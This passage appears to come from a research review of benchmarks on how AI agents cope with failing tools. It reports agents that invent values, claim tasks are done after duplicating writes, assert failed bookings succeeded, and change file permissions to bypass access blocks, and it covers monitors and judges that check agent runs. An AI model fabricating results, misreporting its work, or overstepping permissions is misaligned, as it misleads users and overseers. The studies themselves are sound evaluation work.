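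Testing what an agent tells the user requires grading its final answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) did this for four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. It sorted answers into correct ones, honest failures (the agent reports that the data is unavailable or gives no result) and fabrications (the agent states a wrong or unsupported value as fact). In one run, a file tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

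When a tool returned incomplete data in this way, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access to a file. Of the runs where access was refused, 78.1% ended in an honest failure. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because the incomplete-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for instance when the result had only one row to begin with.

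Different faults might also suit different tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a second experiment that varied only the content the tool returned and kept the tool, the moment and the duration of the fault the same. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with a misleading partial result, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. Because the rates for an empty result and a refusal were close, this suggests that plausible wrong content does more harm than the absence of an error message alone. The size of the effect depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a refusal, while Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% after a refusal.

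Two models judging the same runs also agreed more closely on the three kinds of answer (kappa 0.91) than on a finer classification of the agent's behaviour (kappa 0.58).

### Noticing and recovering

In Kraishan's data as a whole, agents that noticed a fault did not recover more often, though one would expect them to. The recovery rate was 55.6% when the agent treated the result as a problem and 55.7% when it did not.

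This comparison mixes faults that differ in how often agents notice them and how often agents recover. Agents usually notice a missing tool but often fail to recover from it, whereas they often miss an altered value that leaves the end state intact. Kraishan's detection rates imply that altered values make up about two thirds of the trials in which the agent missed the fault and a fifth of those in which it noticed. The trials in which the agent noticed therefore had harder faults on average, which hides any benefit of noticing.

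When Kraishan compared trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed the fault were more likely to recover, with an odds ratio of 1.51. If half of the agents that missed a fault recovered, for example, about 60% of those that noticed it would recover. When Kraishan also adjusted for the model, the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the association therefore arises because models that notice more faults also tend to recover more often. The experiment can't show how much noticing itself helps.

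Agents can also notice a wrong value and still pass it on. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted web search results, code execution results and summaries written by a second agent. Agents often made more tool calls when the results were wrong, which suggests that they suspected a problem. In some of the available reasoning traces, the agent questions the result and states the correct value, but then gives the user the corrupted one without a warning. A score that counts any sign of suspicion as success would miss this failure.

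### Reasoning models and instruct models

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its instruct counterpart on the same task and fault, giving 450 matched pairs of trials. The table shows the reasoning model's rate minus the instruct model's, in percentage points.

| Pair | Noticed the fault | Changed its next action | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
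| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

The reasoning models noticed fewer faults and changed their next action more often, but did not recover more often. The 95% interval for the overall difference in recovery is −9.3 to +4.5 points, so the data are consistent with a small effect in either direction.

Most of the evidence for the first two differences comes from Qwen3. The detection gap for Claude disappears when the analysis includes all of its fault trials rather than only the matched pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had a separate problem with the interface. In an average of 1.8 turns per trial, it wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

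The measure of changed plans also has a weakness, because it counts a change whenever the agent's next action differs from the one that hit the fault. It counts an agent that overlooks an altered value and moves on to the next step, but not one that sensibly retries after a timeout. Some of the extra "replanning" by reasoning models may therefore be failures to detect the fault. Qwen3 has the largest gap in both replanning and detection.

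Studies that look at the final answer found the opposite. Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, and the thinking versions repeated false values less often than the instruct versions. For the 235-billion-parameter model, the rate with web search was 75.7% for the instruct version and 57.7% for the thinking version. With code execution, the rates were 37.9% and 19.2%. When Kaynar and colleagues made their agents act without writing out any reasoning first, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

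These results can be compatible with Kraishan's, because a reasoning model might comment less on a strange tool result and still avoid using it. But they are a reason not to take the comparison as evidence that reasoning makes agents more gullible.

### Warning the agent that tools can be wrong

In the extra trials with the Claude pair, Kraishan added one line to the prompt, asking the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. Detection rose by only 0.6 points for the instruct model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, both within chance variation. Detection of altered values went from 60.6% to 59.6%, so the lack of improvement wasn't due to agents already catching nearly everything.

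*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with the output of a broken calculator. The output had a wrong digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. GPT-3.5 solved 98.7% of the problems with a correct calculator, 85.3% with no calculator, and 22.7% with the broken one. Models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it.

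Sun and colleagues then added a short warning that the tool can give wrong answers and that the model should check them. The table shows accuracy when the models also had to reason step by step.

| Model | Best accuracy without a calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator and warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 29% | 42% |
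| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 93% | 95% |

The warning helped most where a model had been copying the calculator's answer despite being able to do the sum itself. But when Sun and colleagues mixed correct outputs with wrong ones and asked the models only to accept or reject them, warnings also made GPT-3.5 and Command-R more likely to reject correct ones.

The warning worked less well on errors that the experimenters had not planted. Sun and colleagues collected mistakes by two components of a simulated household robot, one that recognises objects and one that plans movements. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 had to decide from a picture and a description of the task whether to accept each output. When the models reasoned step by step, the general warning changed their F1 scores, which reflect both missed errors and false alarms, by at most two points. A checklist of the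 planner's typical failures helped more, raising GPT-4o's score from 57 to 60.

Kraishan suggests that the warning helped in the calculator test because the models had to judge only a single output, whereas an agent in a long task has to notice a wrong value while following a plan. The type of value may matter as much, since a model can check a sum by redoing it but can't work out a car's fuel level or an account balance from its own knowledge.

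Models often don't check a tool's result even when they can. Yang and colleagues gave 14 newer models arithmetic problems and falsified the output of the code the models ran. GPT-5.4-mini could solve 93.1% of the problems without running code, but repeated the false output on 49.1% of those. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated it on only 7.1% of the problems it could solve without code.

Kraishan's results come from a small Claude model and from DeepSeek and Qwen models that were already old when the study appeared, so the rates may not hold for stronger systems. Newer models still have the weakness, though. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on factual questions with falsified search results. All four repeated a plausible false answer about half the time. They did so in 33.3% to 40.0% of cases even on questions they had answered correctly without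 searching.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, instructions to verify results reduced this copying across all three tools, with little loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Kraishan's result for one line and one pair of models therefore doesn't show that such prompts are useless. Their effect seems to depend on whether the agent has a reason to doubt the particular result. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. The fabrication rate fell from 15% to 6% after a refused file, but went from 38% to 40% with incomplete data. An agent that adds up half a table isn't knowingly inventing anything, so an instruction to be honest gives it no reason to look for the missing rows.

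## Retrying, switching tools or stopping after a tool fails

An agent that notices a fault still has to choose how to respond. Suppose the booking agent's call to `update_reservation_flights` fails. If the server was briefly overloaded, the agent should send the same call again. If the tool rejected the format of the date, the agent should correct the call. If the airline has withdrawn the tool, the agent should look for another that does the same job, and if the ticket doesn't allow changes, it should stop and tell the customer. The wrong choice can waste the run on retries of a refused call or abandon a nearly finished task because of a one-second delay.

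An agent can't always tell from the error message whether to retry, switch tools or stop. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) give the example of a missing file, where the agent might need to try another path, use another command or report the problem to the user.

### Tasks with more than one route

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark built around the choice between retrying, switching tools and stopping after a tool fails. It has 400 tasks at four levels of complexity and 270 simulated tools for jobs such as booking flights and controlling household devices.

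| Level | Routes to the goal | Average number of calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | One chain of tools and no alternative | 5.3 |
| C2 | One step has a substitute | 5.8 |
| C3 | A whole chain of tools can replace another chain | 6.7 |
| C4 | Several such choices, with six valid routes per task on average | 11.0 |

Zhu and colleagues work out every valid route through a task before they write the request. A language model links tools into a graph in which the output of one tool feeds later ones. Some steps can be done by any of several interchangeable tools or chains of tools, so a program can list all the ways to finish the task. A model then writes a matching request, such as a question about Apple's share price in euros. Another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the task stays in the benchmark only if the two graphs match.

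Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults. Each fault is either explicit (loud) or implicit (quiet), and either transient (affecting only the first call) or permanent. In a group of interchangeable tools, the fault affects only the one the agent calls first. The agent therefore can't avoid the fault by luck, but it always has another route at levels C2 to C4. At C1, if the fault is permanent, the agent can only stop and report.

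The quiet faults are deliberately obvious enough for an agent to notice by common sense, unlike many of the altered values in Kraishan's experiment. A price might be −$50, a request for the weather in Beijing might return Tokyo's, or a confirmed booking might have no booking number.

The recovery rate in ToolMaze counts only runs in which the agent met the fault:

recovery rate = (runs in which the agent met the fault and took a valid recovery step) ÷ (runs in which the agent met the fault)

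After a tool fails, an agent can validly retry if the fault is transient, switch to another route, or stop if the task has become impossible. A run can count as recovered even if it later fails for another reason. Zhu and colleagues also measure the cost of recovery, which is 1 − (fewest calls needed ÷ calls made) for a successful run and 1 for a failed one. An agent that succeeds in ten calls when five would do has a cost of 0.5.

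The table gives recovery rates for six of the nine models and the share of tasks they solved in runs without a fault. In the faulted runs, the agent's prompt included a warning that tools might fail.

| Model | Solved without a fault | Loud, transient | Loud, permanent | Quiet, transient | Quiet, permanent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 57.7% | 27.8% | 9.9% | 12.1% |
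| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 83.0% | 33.6% | 15.4% | 9.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 75.2% | 38.7% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 90.4% | 47.9% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 90.6% | 38.9% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 90.2% | 53.1% | 55.0% | 29.4% |
| Average of all nine | 60.7% | 81.4% | 38.1% | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Most models retry successfully after a temporary error message. They do far worse when a retry can't help, and how much worse depends on what they must do instead. Under permanent loud faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered in 61.1% of runs where it could replace one step (C2), 35.0% where it had to replace a whole chain (C3), and 25.8% where it should have stopped (C1). DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did best at C2, with 72.6%.

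The warning in the prompt has a large effect. It tells the agent to consider whether a result makes sense, to remember that other combinations of tools may work, and to stop and report if none does. The ordinary prompt tells the agent to complete every sub-task and doesn't mention stopping. At C1 with a permanent loud fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9% of tasks with the ordinary prompt and 60% with the warning. So Gemini may have scored low without the warning partly because it was obeying the prompt. But the warning also raised its success under transient quiet faults from 6.8% to 43.3%, where the agent had to notice a bad value and ask again. This effect is much larger than the one Kraishan got from one line about checking results.

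Zhu and colleagues also compared the six open models by size. With each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), success on clean tasks rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points. They conclude that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task completion and is a separate ability. Six models from four developers are weak evidence for this. Qwen3.5 is the only model family in the set with two sizes, and the larger version has about eleven times as many parameters. Its success rate, averaged over the two sets of clean runs, was only about 3.5 points higher than the smaller version's, and its recovery rate was about 3 points higher. Much of the difference between the two rates of improvement may therefore come from differences between developers rather than from size.

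### Where the error message appears

Woo and colleagues tested whether where an error message appears in a conversation affects the agent's response. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Normally an error reaches the model inside the tool's own message. They compared this with restating the error as a note in a user's message, and tested each version with and without a sentence of guidance, for example that the failure is temporary and a retry should work.

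When the error was left in the tool's message and the models had no guidance, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. With the note, the same five almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that models flagged false claims more often when the claims appeared under a different role.

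However, the note in this experiment also replaced the record of the failed call, and Llama-3.1-8B then kept calling tools after errors that it couldn't fix. It did so in all 60 cases even when the note ended by telling it not to call any tool again. When Woo and colleagues put the note in a new user turn after the failed exchange, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. They therefore chose to keep the failed call in the history and add the note after it. In tests on errors inserted into recorded sessions of a coding agent, this raised the share of correct next actions by 34.4 percentage points over the unchanged conversation for each of the two models they tried.

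They then built the form into an inference engine, the software that runs a model, to detect errors and add notes automatically. Success on ToolMaze's explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from transient faults. Qwen3-8B, for example, passed 43% of the tasks with these faults, up from 3%. These comparisons switch the whole system on or off, so the gains combine the effect of adding guidance with the effect of where it is placed.

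The engine often failed to identify the type of error. It gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. A program with access to the type of every injected fault did 16.8 and 18.5 points better in the two size groups, even though it left its guidance in the tool's message. Good information about the fault may therefore matter more than where it appears.

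The engine made no measurable difference on Kraishan's 24 tasks (−1.1 and +0.5 points). It gave no guidance about the missing tool because that error has no single correct response. The score also depends on the end state of a long task, and one better decision may not change that state.

Quiet faults produce no error message for such a system to detect. Panthi and Abdelfattah instead checked each result against expected properties. When a result violated one, they attached a notice listing the violated property and the tools available for recovery. They tested this on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with quiet faults. Woo and colleagues report that success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%.

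### When advice makes an agent give up

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) shows that advice about recovery can also do harm. It tests agents in a real but isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Each agent has to read some files, check the existing issues (entries in the project's list of problems), create one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplies the exact wording of the issue and the report, so the task tests whether the agent can carry out the steps. The injected faults include a rate limit that blocks writes for one or five seconds, a burst of server errors, a forged verification result and the loss of a permission halfway through.

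Gupta planned 1,944 runs with three models. When an agent tries to finish with steps missing, the harness can give it one more turn. In the neutral condition, the harness tells the agent only that it may keep or revise its answer. In the guided condition, the harness lists the unfinished steps and tells the agent to report the task as incomplete if any remain blocked. Both conditions allow the extra turn, so comparing them isolates the effect of the advice better than comparing advice with no message.

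A run succeeds only if the end state is right, the agent did the required reading and checking, and it gave a valid final report. The differences below come from matched pairs of runs, and the last column shows how far the missing runs could change them.

| Model | Success with neutral message | Success with advice | Difference in points | Possible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 142 of 216 | 124 of 216 | −8.33 | none missing |
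| GPT-4.1 mini | 104 of 212 | 101 of 210 | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 of 200 | 73 of 198 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

GPT-4o mini did better with the neutral message in 20 of the matched pairs and with the advice in two. All 20 involved a rate limit that would have cleared within five seconds. Each time, the advised agent still had six tools available, called none of them and reported that it couldn't finish. The instruction to report blocked steps may have caused this, but Gupta could not attribute it to any one part of the message in follow-up tests.

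A later version of the advice worked better. It included what the harness had recorded about the agent's earlier calls, for example that a write had succeeded although the reply never arrived. In a 624-run study of GPT-4o mini on six new but related tasks, agents reached the right end state in 161 of 192 planned runs with this advice (one outcome is unknown) and in 142 of 192 with a neutral message. Most of the benefit probably came from the added information rather than from encouragement, but the experiment didn't test the two separately. A deployed system can give such advice only if its harness receives and keeps the outcome of each call.

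The advice had almost no room to improve the results of stronger models. On an earlier set of tasks with the same method, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the right end state in 84 of 96 runs each with the advice, with a neutral message and with neither. GPT-6.1 Sol reached it in 83 or 84, depending on the condition. Both models completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, so the test can't distinguish between them or show whether advice helps. Advice can still hurt a strong model. In a separate experiment with the older advice, Sol did worse in 17 matched pairs and better in none, a loss of 7.91 points. All 17 pairs involved bursts of server errors.

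### Retries that duplicate a write

A retry is safe only if the failed call did nothing. This is always true in ToolMaze, because the benchmark returns the error instead of running the tool. In a real system, a server can complete a request and then fail to send its reply. Suppose the booking agent tries to charge a customer $90 and the call times out. The agent sees the same message whether or not the payment went through, and if it did, a retry charges the customer twice.

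Checking whether an action went through before retrying it reduces the risk of duplicates but doesn't remove it. In one run from Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's call to publish a LinkedIn announcement timed out. The agent listed the recent posts before publishing again, but the original request then went through late, leaving two copies. The agent reported the task as completed. GPT-5.4 mini also reported success after sending an email twice following a server error.

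In another of Li's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 attached an idempotency key to its first request, a unique label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. After the timeout, the agent could retry without checking whether the first request had succeeded, and only one post appeared. This works only if the tool supports such keys. These individual runs show how duplicates arise, but not how often.

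Woo and colleagues acknowledge the same danger in their own system, which tells models that a retry should succeed after a temporary failure. They recommend limiting this guidance to calls that only read data or are known to be safe to repeat. A benchmark that rewards every retry after a timeout could favour agents that would send duplicate payments.

### Inventing the missing result

When an agent has no way left to complete a task, it should say so, but some agents make up a result instead. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. Although it had no data, the agent wrote a result file in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. With the error notes switched on, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. Six tasks per model are too few to estimate these rates precisely.

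In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, fabricated results were most common among agents that hardly retried. Under persistent faults, 20.7% of runs with at most one retry ended in fabrication, compared with 7.0% of runs with three or more. But this comparison mixes different faults. A tool that returns half a table doesn't visibly fail, so the agent has no failed call to retry and the run falls in the low-retry group. When a tool refused access outright, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Retrying itself therefore seems to have little effect on fabrication.

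Kaynar and colleagues normally blocked agents from changing the permissions of files they couldn't open. When the researchers removed this block, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on the affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. These correct answers are scored as recovery, but under Woo and colleagues' classification, an agent that meets a permission error should stop and tell the user. A correct answer doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V4 was entitled to open the file, because that depends on who set the permission and why.

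Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, which combines a stronger model with ordinary code. The code checks whether the figures in an answer appear in any tool result, and recomputes simple totals and averages. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer. Across all faults, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With incomplete data, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total computed from half the rows still matches what the tool returned. An earlier monitor, which used a model to judge whether an answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

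Having an agent reflect on its own failures may not help either. Kaynar and colleagues cite ReliabilityBench (Gupta, 2026), a benchmark that combines tool faults with other disturbances. Under these combined conditions, an agent designed to reflect on its mistakes was less robust than one that only alternated between reasoning and acting.

### Faults inside the model

In all of these experiments, the tools fail and the model works normally. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) damaged the model instead. They flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight (one of the numbers that determine the model's output), as a memory error in a graphics processor might. The damage lasts for the whole run, so the agent has to correct its mistakes with the same faulty model that made them.

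They measured recovery on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools over several turns. Some of the faulty models produced malformed tool calls, and others repeated a single token until they reached their output limit (a "token storm"). The table shows how often the agent still completed the task after each kind of error.

| Model | After a malformed tool call | After a token storm |
| --- | --- | --- |
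| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 3.3% | 0% |

Some agents recovered from malformed calls by noticing that the change they wanted had not happened and sending a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's description and found the mismatch. The reported rates count completed tasks, so failures unrelated to the malformed call also lower them. On one set of AgentDojo tasks, even the undamaged Qwen3.6-27B succeeded only 56% of the time.

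The zeros for token storms are due to a rule in the harness as well as the state of the model. A storm contains no valid action, so AgentDojo ends the run for lack of progress. A harness that discarded the output and queried the model again would give the agent another chance, though the same damaged weight might cause another storm.

Some damaged models gave no such visible sign. They produced fluent text and valid tool calls that contained a wrong number or an unjustified change to a transaction. The tool carries out such a call and returns no error, so nothing prompts the agent to retry, switch tools or stop.

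## Whether the agent had seen evidence against the false value

Kraishan's judge decides whether an agent noticed a fault, but not whether the agent could have noticed it. An agent that quotes a false fare after seeing the true one has ignored evidence, while one that never saw the true fare has at most failed to look for it. In *SSCBench*, Xincheng He, Wanli Dong and colleagues separate these cases by recording when the contradicting evidence appeared in each run.

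### Two runs with the same false claim

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to change a reservation. The agent calls the update tool, but the experimenter's software blocks the change and still returns "status: success". The database keeps the old flight, so a call to `get_reservation_details` would show that the change failed.

In run A, the agent tells the customer that it has changed the flight and then reads the reservation. In run B, the agent reads the unchanged reservation first and still makes the same claim. Both runs contain the same fault and the same false statement, but only the agent in run B contradicted something it had already seen. SSCBench describes this difference using four points in time.

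| Time | What happens | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *T*_F | The agent receives the false value | step 1 | step 1 |
| *T*_E | Valid evidence against it is fully visible to the agent | step 3 | step 2 |
| *T*_S | The agent first uses the affected fact | step 2 | step 3 |
| *T*_U | The agent first relies on the false value | step 2 | step 3 |

A use is any message or tool call whose content depends on the fact, whether or not the agent gets the fact right. A faulty reliance is a use that treats the false value as true, and a run with at least one faulty reliance has adopted the fault. If the agent writes "The system reports success, but I will confirm it", that message is a use but not a faulty reliance, so *T*_S comes before *T*_U.

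Evidence counts as early if it appears before the first use (*T*_E < *T*_S) and as late if it appears after (*T*_S < *T*_E). If it never appears, *T*_E is infinite. The first use is the dividing line because it also occurs in runs where the agent avoids the error, which allows a comparison between agents that resisted the fault and agents that adopted it.

### What counts as evidence

An observation is valid evidence against the false value only if it meets five conditions:

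- Authority: its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the false value. The agent's own guesses don't qualify.
- Entity: it concerns the same thing, here the same reservation.
- Scope: it concerns the same state or request. A look at the reservation before the update says nothing about whether the update worked.
- Independence: it rests on information that the experimenter did not alter to agree with the false value.
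- Sufficiency: it contradicts the false value when combined with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools. Facts known only to the experimenter don't count.

The last condition excludes many mismatches that look like evidence. For example, the price on an order may differ from the current catalogue price, but no rule requires the two to match.

A test case is also admitted only if the researchers show at least one continuation from the fault in which the evidence appears before the agent first uses the false value. That continuation must run in the faulted environment, with the agent's normal permissions and with arguments the agent could have obtained itself. So if an agent never sees the evidence in an admitted case, it had a way to get it and didn't take it.

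### What the agents had seen

The researchers built 120 cases from the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, 30 for each of four faults. One fault moves the return date of a round trip earlier, so that it conflicts with the outbound date in the same tool result. Another changes the type of a payment method but leaves its identifier unchanged. A third changes an option of an ordered item, such as its colour, which the agent can check against the product's record. The fourth is the blocked reservation change.

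Five models ran these cases, each only on tasks it had first solved without a fault. This gave 1,191 faulted runs, including repetitions. The table covers the first repetition of each case.

| Fault | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence seen | Runs that adopted the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return date | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Payment type | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
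| Item option | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| Blocked change | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

(The adoption figure for item options leaves out control cases and runs that the researchers couldn't classify.)

For the blocked change, the agent adopted the fault in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In 57 of those 101 runs, it never saw that the booking had failed, and in another 27 it saw the evidence only after it had first used the false value. Only in the remaining 17 did the agent make its false claim despite evidence it already had, so the 72% is not the rate at which agents ignore a failed booking.

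Agents adopted the false value less often when they had looked at the reservation early. They adopted it in 17 of the 57 runs with early evidence (30%) and in all 84 runs with late or no evidence. This comparison doesn't prove that the evidence made the difference, because an agent that checks its work may be more careful in other ways too.

A further test with matched runs gives stronger evidence. When the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back, the number of runs with early evidence against the false value fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which the agent adopted that value rose from 76 to all 115. In another test, they changed the database to agree with the false message. Adoption rose from 47 to all 56 runs, so at least some agents had been rejecting the false value because the database contradicted it.

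The models differed most in whether they looked at all.

| Model | Runs with a blocked change | Evidence before first use | After | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the fault in all 30 runs, but it never saw the evidence against it, so these runs can't show whether it would have ignored that evidence. Luna always checked first and adopted the fault once. At least 13 of the 17 runs that went against early evidence came from DeepSeek Flash, so the 30% figure mostly describes one model. The order of events can also vary for the same model and case. Of the 89 combinations run more than once, 11 changed category between repetitions.

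Evidence can also be visible but hard to notice. In every return-date run, the evidence arrived in the same tool result as the false date, and every agent still adopted the date. To catch the error, the agent had to compare two dates that it had no particular reason to compare. An error is easier to notice when an agent reads a reservation back after changing it, because the agent is already checking whether the change worked. Early evidence therefore shows that the agent had the information, but not how easy the information was to use.

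### Rates of ignored faults

Most studies report how often agents adopted the false value across all runs in which the fault appeared. In the web-search test by Yang and colleagues, agents repeated a plausible false answer in an average of 68.0% of the runs where it appeared in a search result, whether or not they also saw a source that contradicted it. This figure measures how far a false result spreads, which matters to anyone who depends on the answer, but it doesn't measure how often agents disregard contrary evidence.

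Yang and colleagues also report a rate of 56.4% for questions that the models had answered correctly without searching. This shows that the models often had the right answer available. SSCBench defines evidence as an observation from outside the model, so a remembered answer doesn't qualify, and an agent may be right to trust a fresh search result over its own memory.

Counting only ignored evidence would let an agent avoid blame by never checking anything. A study of the blocked booking needs to measure both how often the agent checks before it answers and how often it makes the false claim after checking.

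The last message of a run also doesn't reliably show what happened earlier. Among the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation only after their first claim, 26 no longer stood by the claim at the end. Among the 17 that had seen it beforehand, 14 still stood by the claim. Late evidence about an item's option had less effect, and 20 of 32 agents continued to endorse the wrong option. The researchers distinguish between preventing an error, withdrawing it later and repairing its effects. The agent in run A might withdraw its false claim, but the customer could already have cancelled a hotel because of it.

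### Judges that flag correct runs

Language models used as judges are often evaluated by recall, the share of faulty runs that they flag. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows that a judge can have high recall even when the fault is not visible to it.

The test uses 400 labelled trajectories from a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. Of these, 100 are clean and 300 have one fault each. A program makes each faulty run by changing a single step of a correct run, which Mohammadi calls its clean parent. Four of the six fault types leave the reply to the customer unchanged.

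One judge, based on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. For the four types that don't change the reply, it received the same text for the faulty run as for the clean parent. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

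The calculation for three types of fault is as follows.

| Fault | Faulty runs flagged | Clean parents flagged | Paired discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent looks up the order twice and never reads the refund policy | 17 of 50 (34%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 0 |
| The reply contains an invented promise | 25 of 50 (50%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | +0.16 |
| The agent stops before resolving the request | 50 of 50 (100%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | +0.66 |

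The 34% recall for the skipped policy therefore comes entirely from the judge's tendency to flag some correct replies. How often it did so depended on the request. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent correctly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed order, so faults that can occur only in refunds, such as skipping the eligibility check, seemed easier to detect. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four invisible types fell to 20–26%, while discrimination stayed at zero.

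The same model did much better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 used the same sentence about a voucher. A smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, so its recall was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero.

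Even the better judge may do worse on real errors. Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-by-step judge flagged 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The 7 it missed ended with replies that read as if the request had been resolved, which none of the planted early stops did.

Other studies have found the subtraction useful in different settings. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in the runs of agents that work with medical records and tested six judges. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the full trajectory, their average discrimination was 0.75. Showing judges the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and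 the system's responses made them worse, by 0.18, at catching misreported values, perhaps because a confident explanation is persuasive. Ghafouri also reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts. In 9 of them, the judge had stated the contradiction but still passed the run.

A verifier can distinguish most faulty runs from clean ones, at least when the faults are planted. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested their own verifier, which looks up evidence in the trajectory and the end state and checks each claim against its source. On 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, it detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs, a difference of 95 percentage points.

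The subtraction accounts for a judge's baseline, much as Kraishan's 26.8% rate of complaints in clean runs provides a baseline for an agent. Studies of recovery also need a comparison beyond clean runs, because a grader has to distinguish an agent that relied on a false value from one that saw the same value but did not rely on it.

### Finding the moment of reliance

*SSCBench* tests this directly. Three reviewers independently read 120 faulted trajectories, and a fourth settled any disagreement. They found that the agent had adopted the fault in 88 runs and not in the other 32. The researchers compared several automated graders with these labels. One grader adapts AgentRx, an existing tool for diagnosing failed runs.

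| Grader | F1 for adoption | Exact step of first faulty reliance | Flagged among the 32 runs without adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model with the trajectory | 0.64 | 34% | 15 |
| The same, with a description of the fault and the evidence against it | 0.82 | 49% | 16 |
| AgentRx, adapted to use that description | 0.82 | 51% | 16 |
| Rules derived from normal database states | 0.77 | 0% | 29 |

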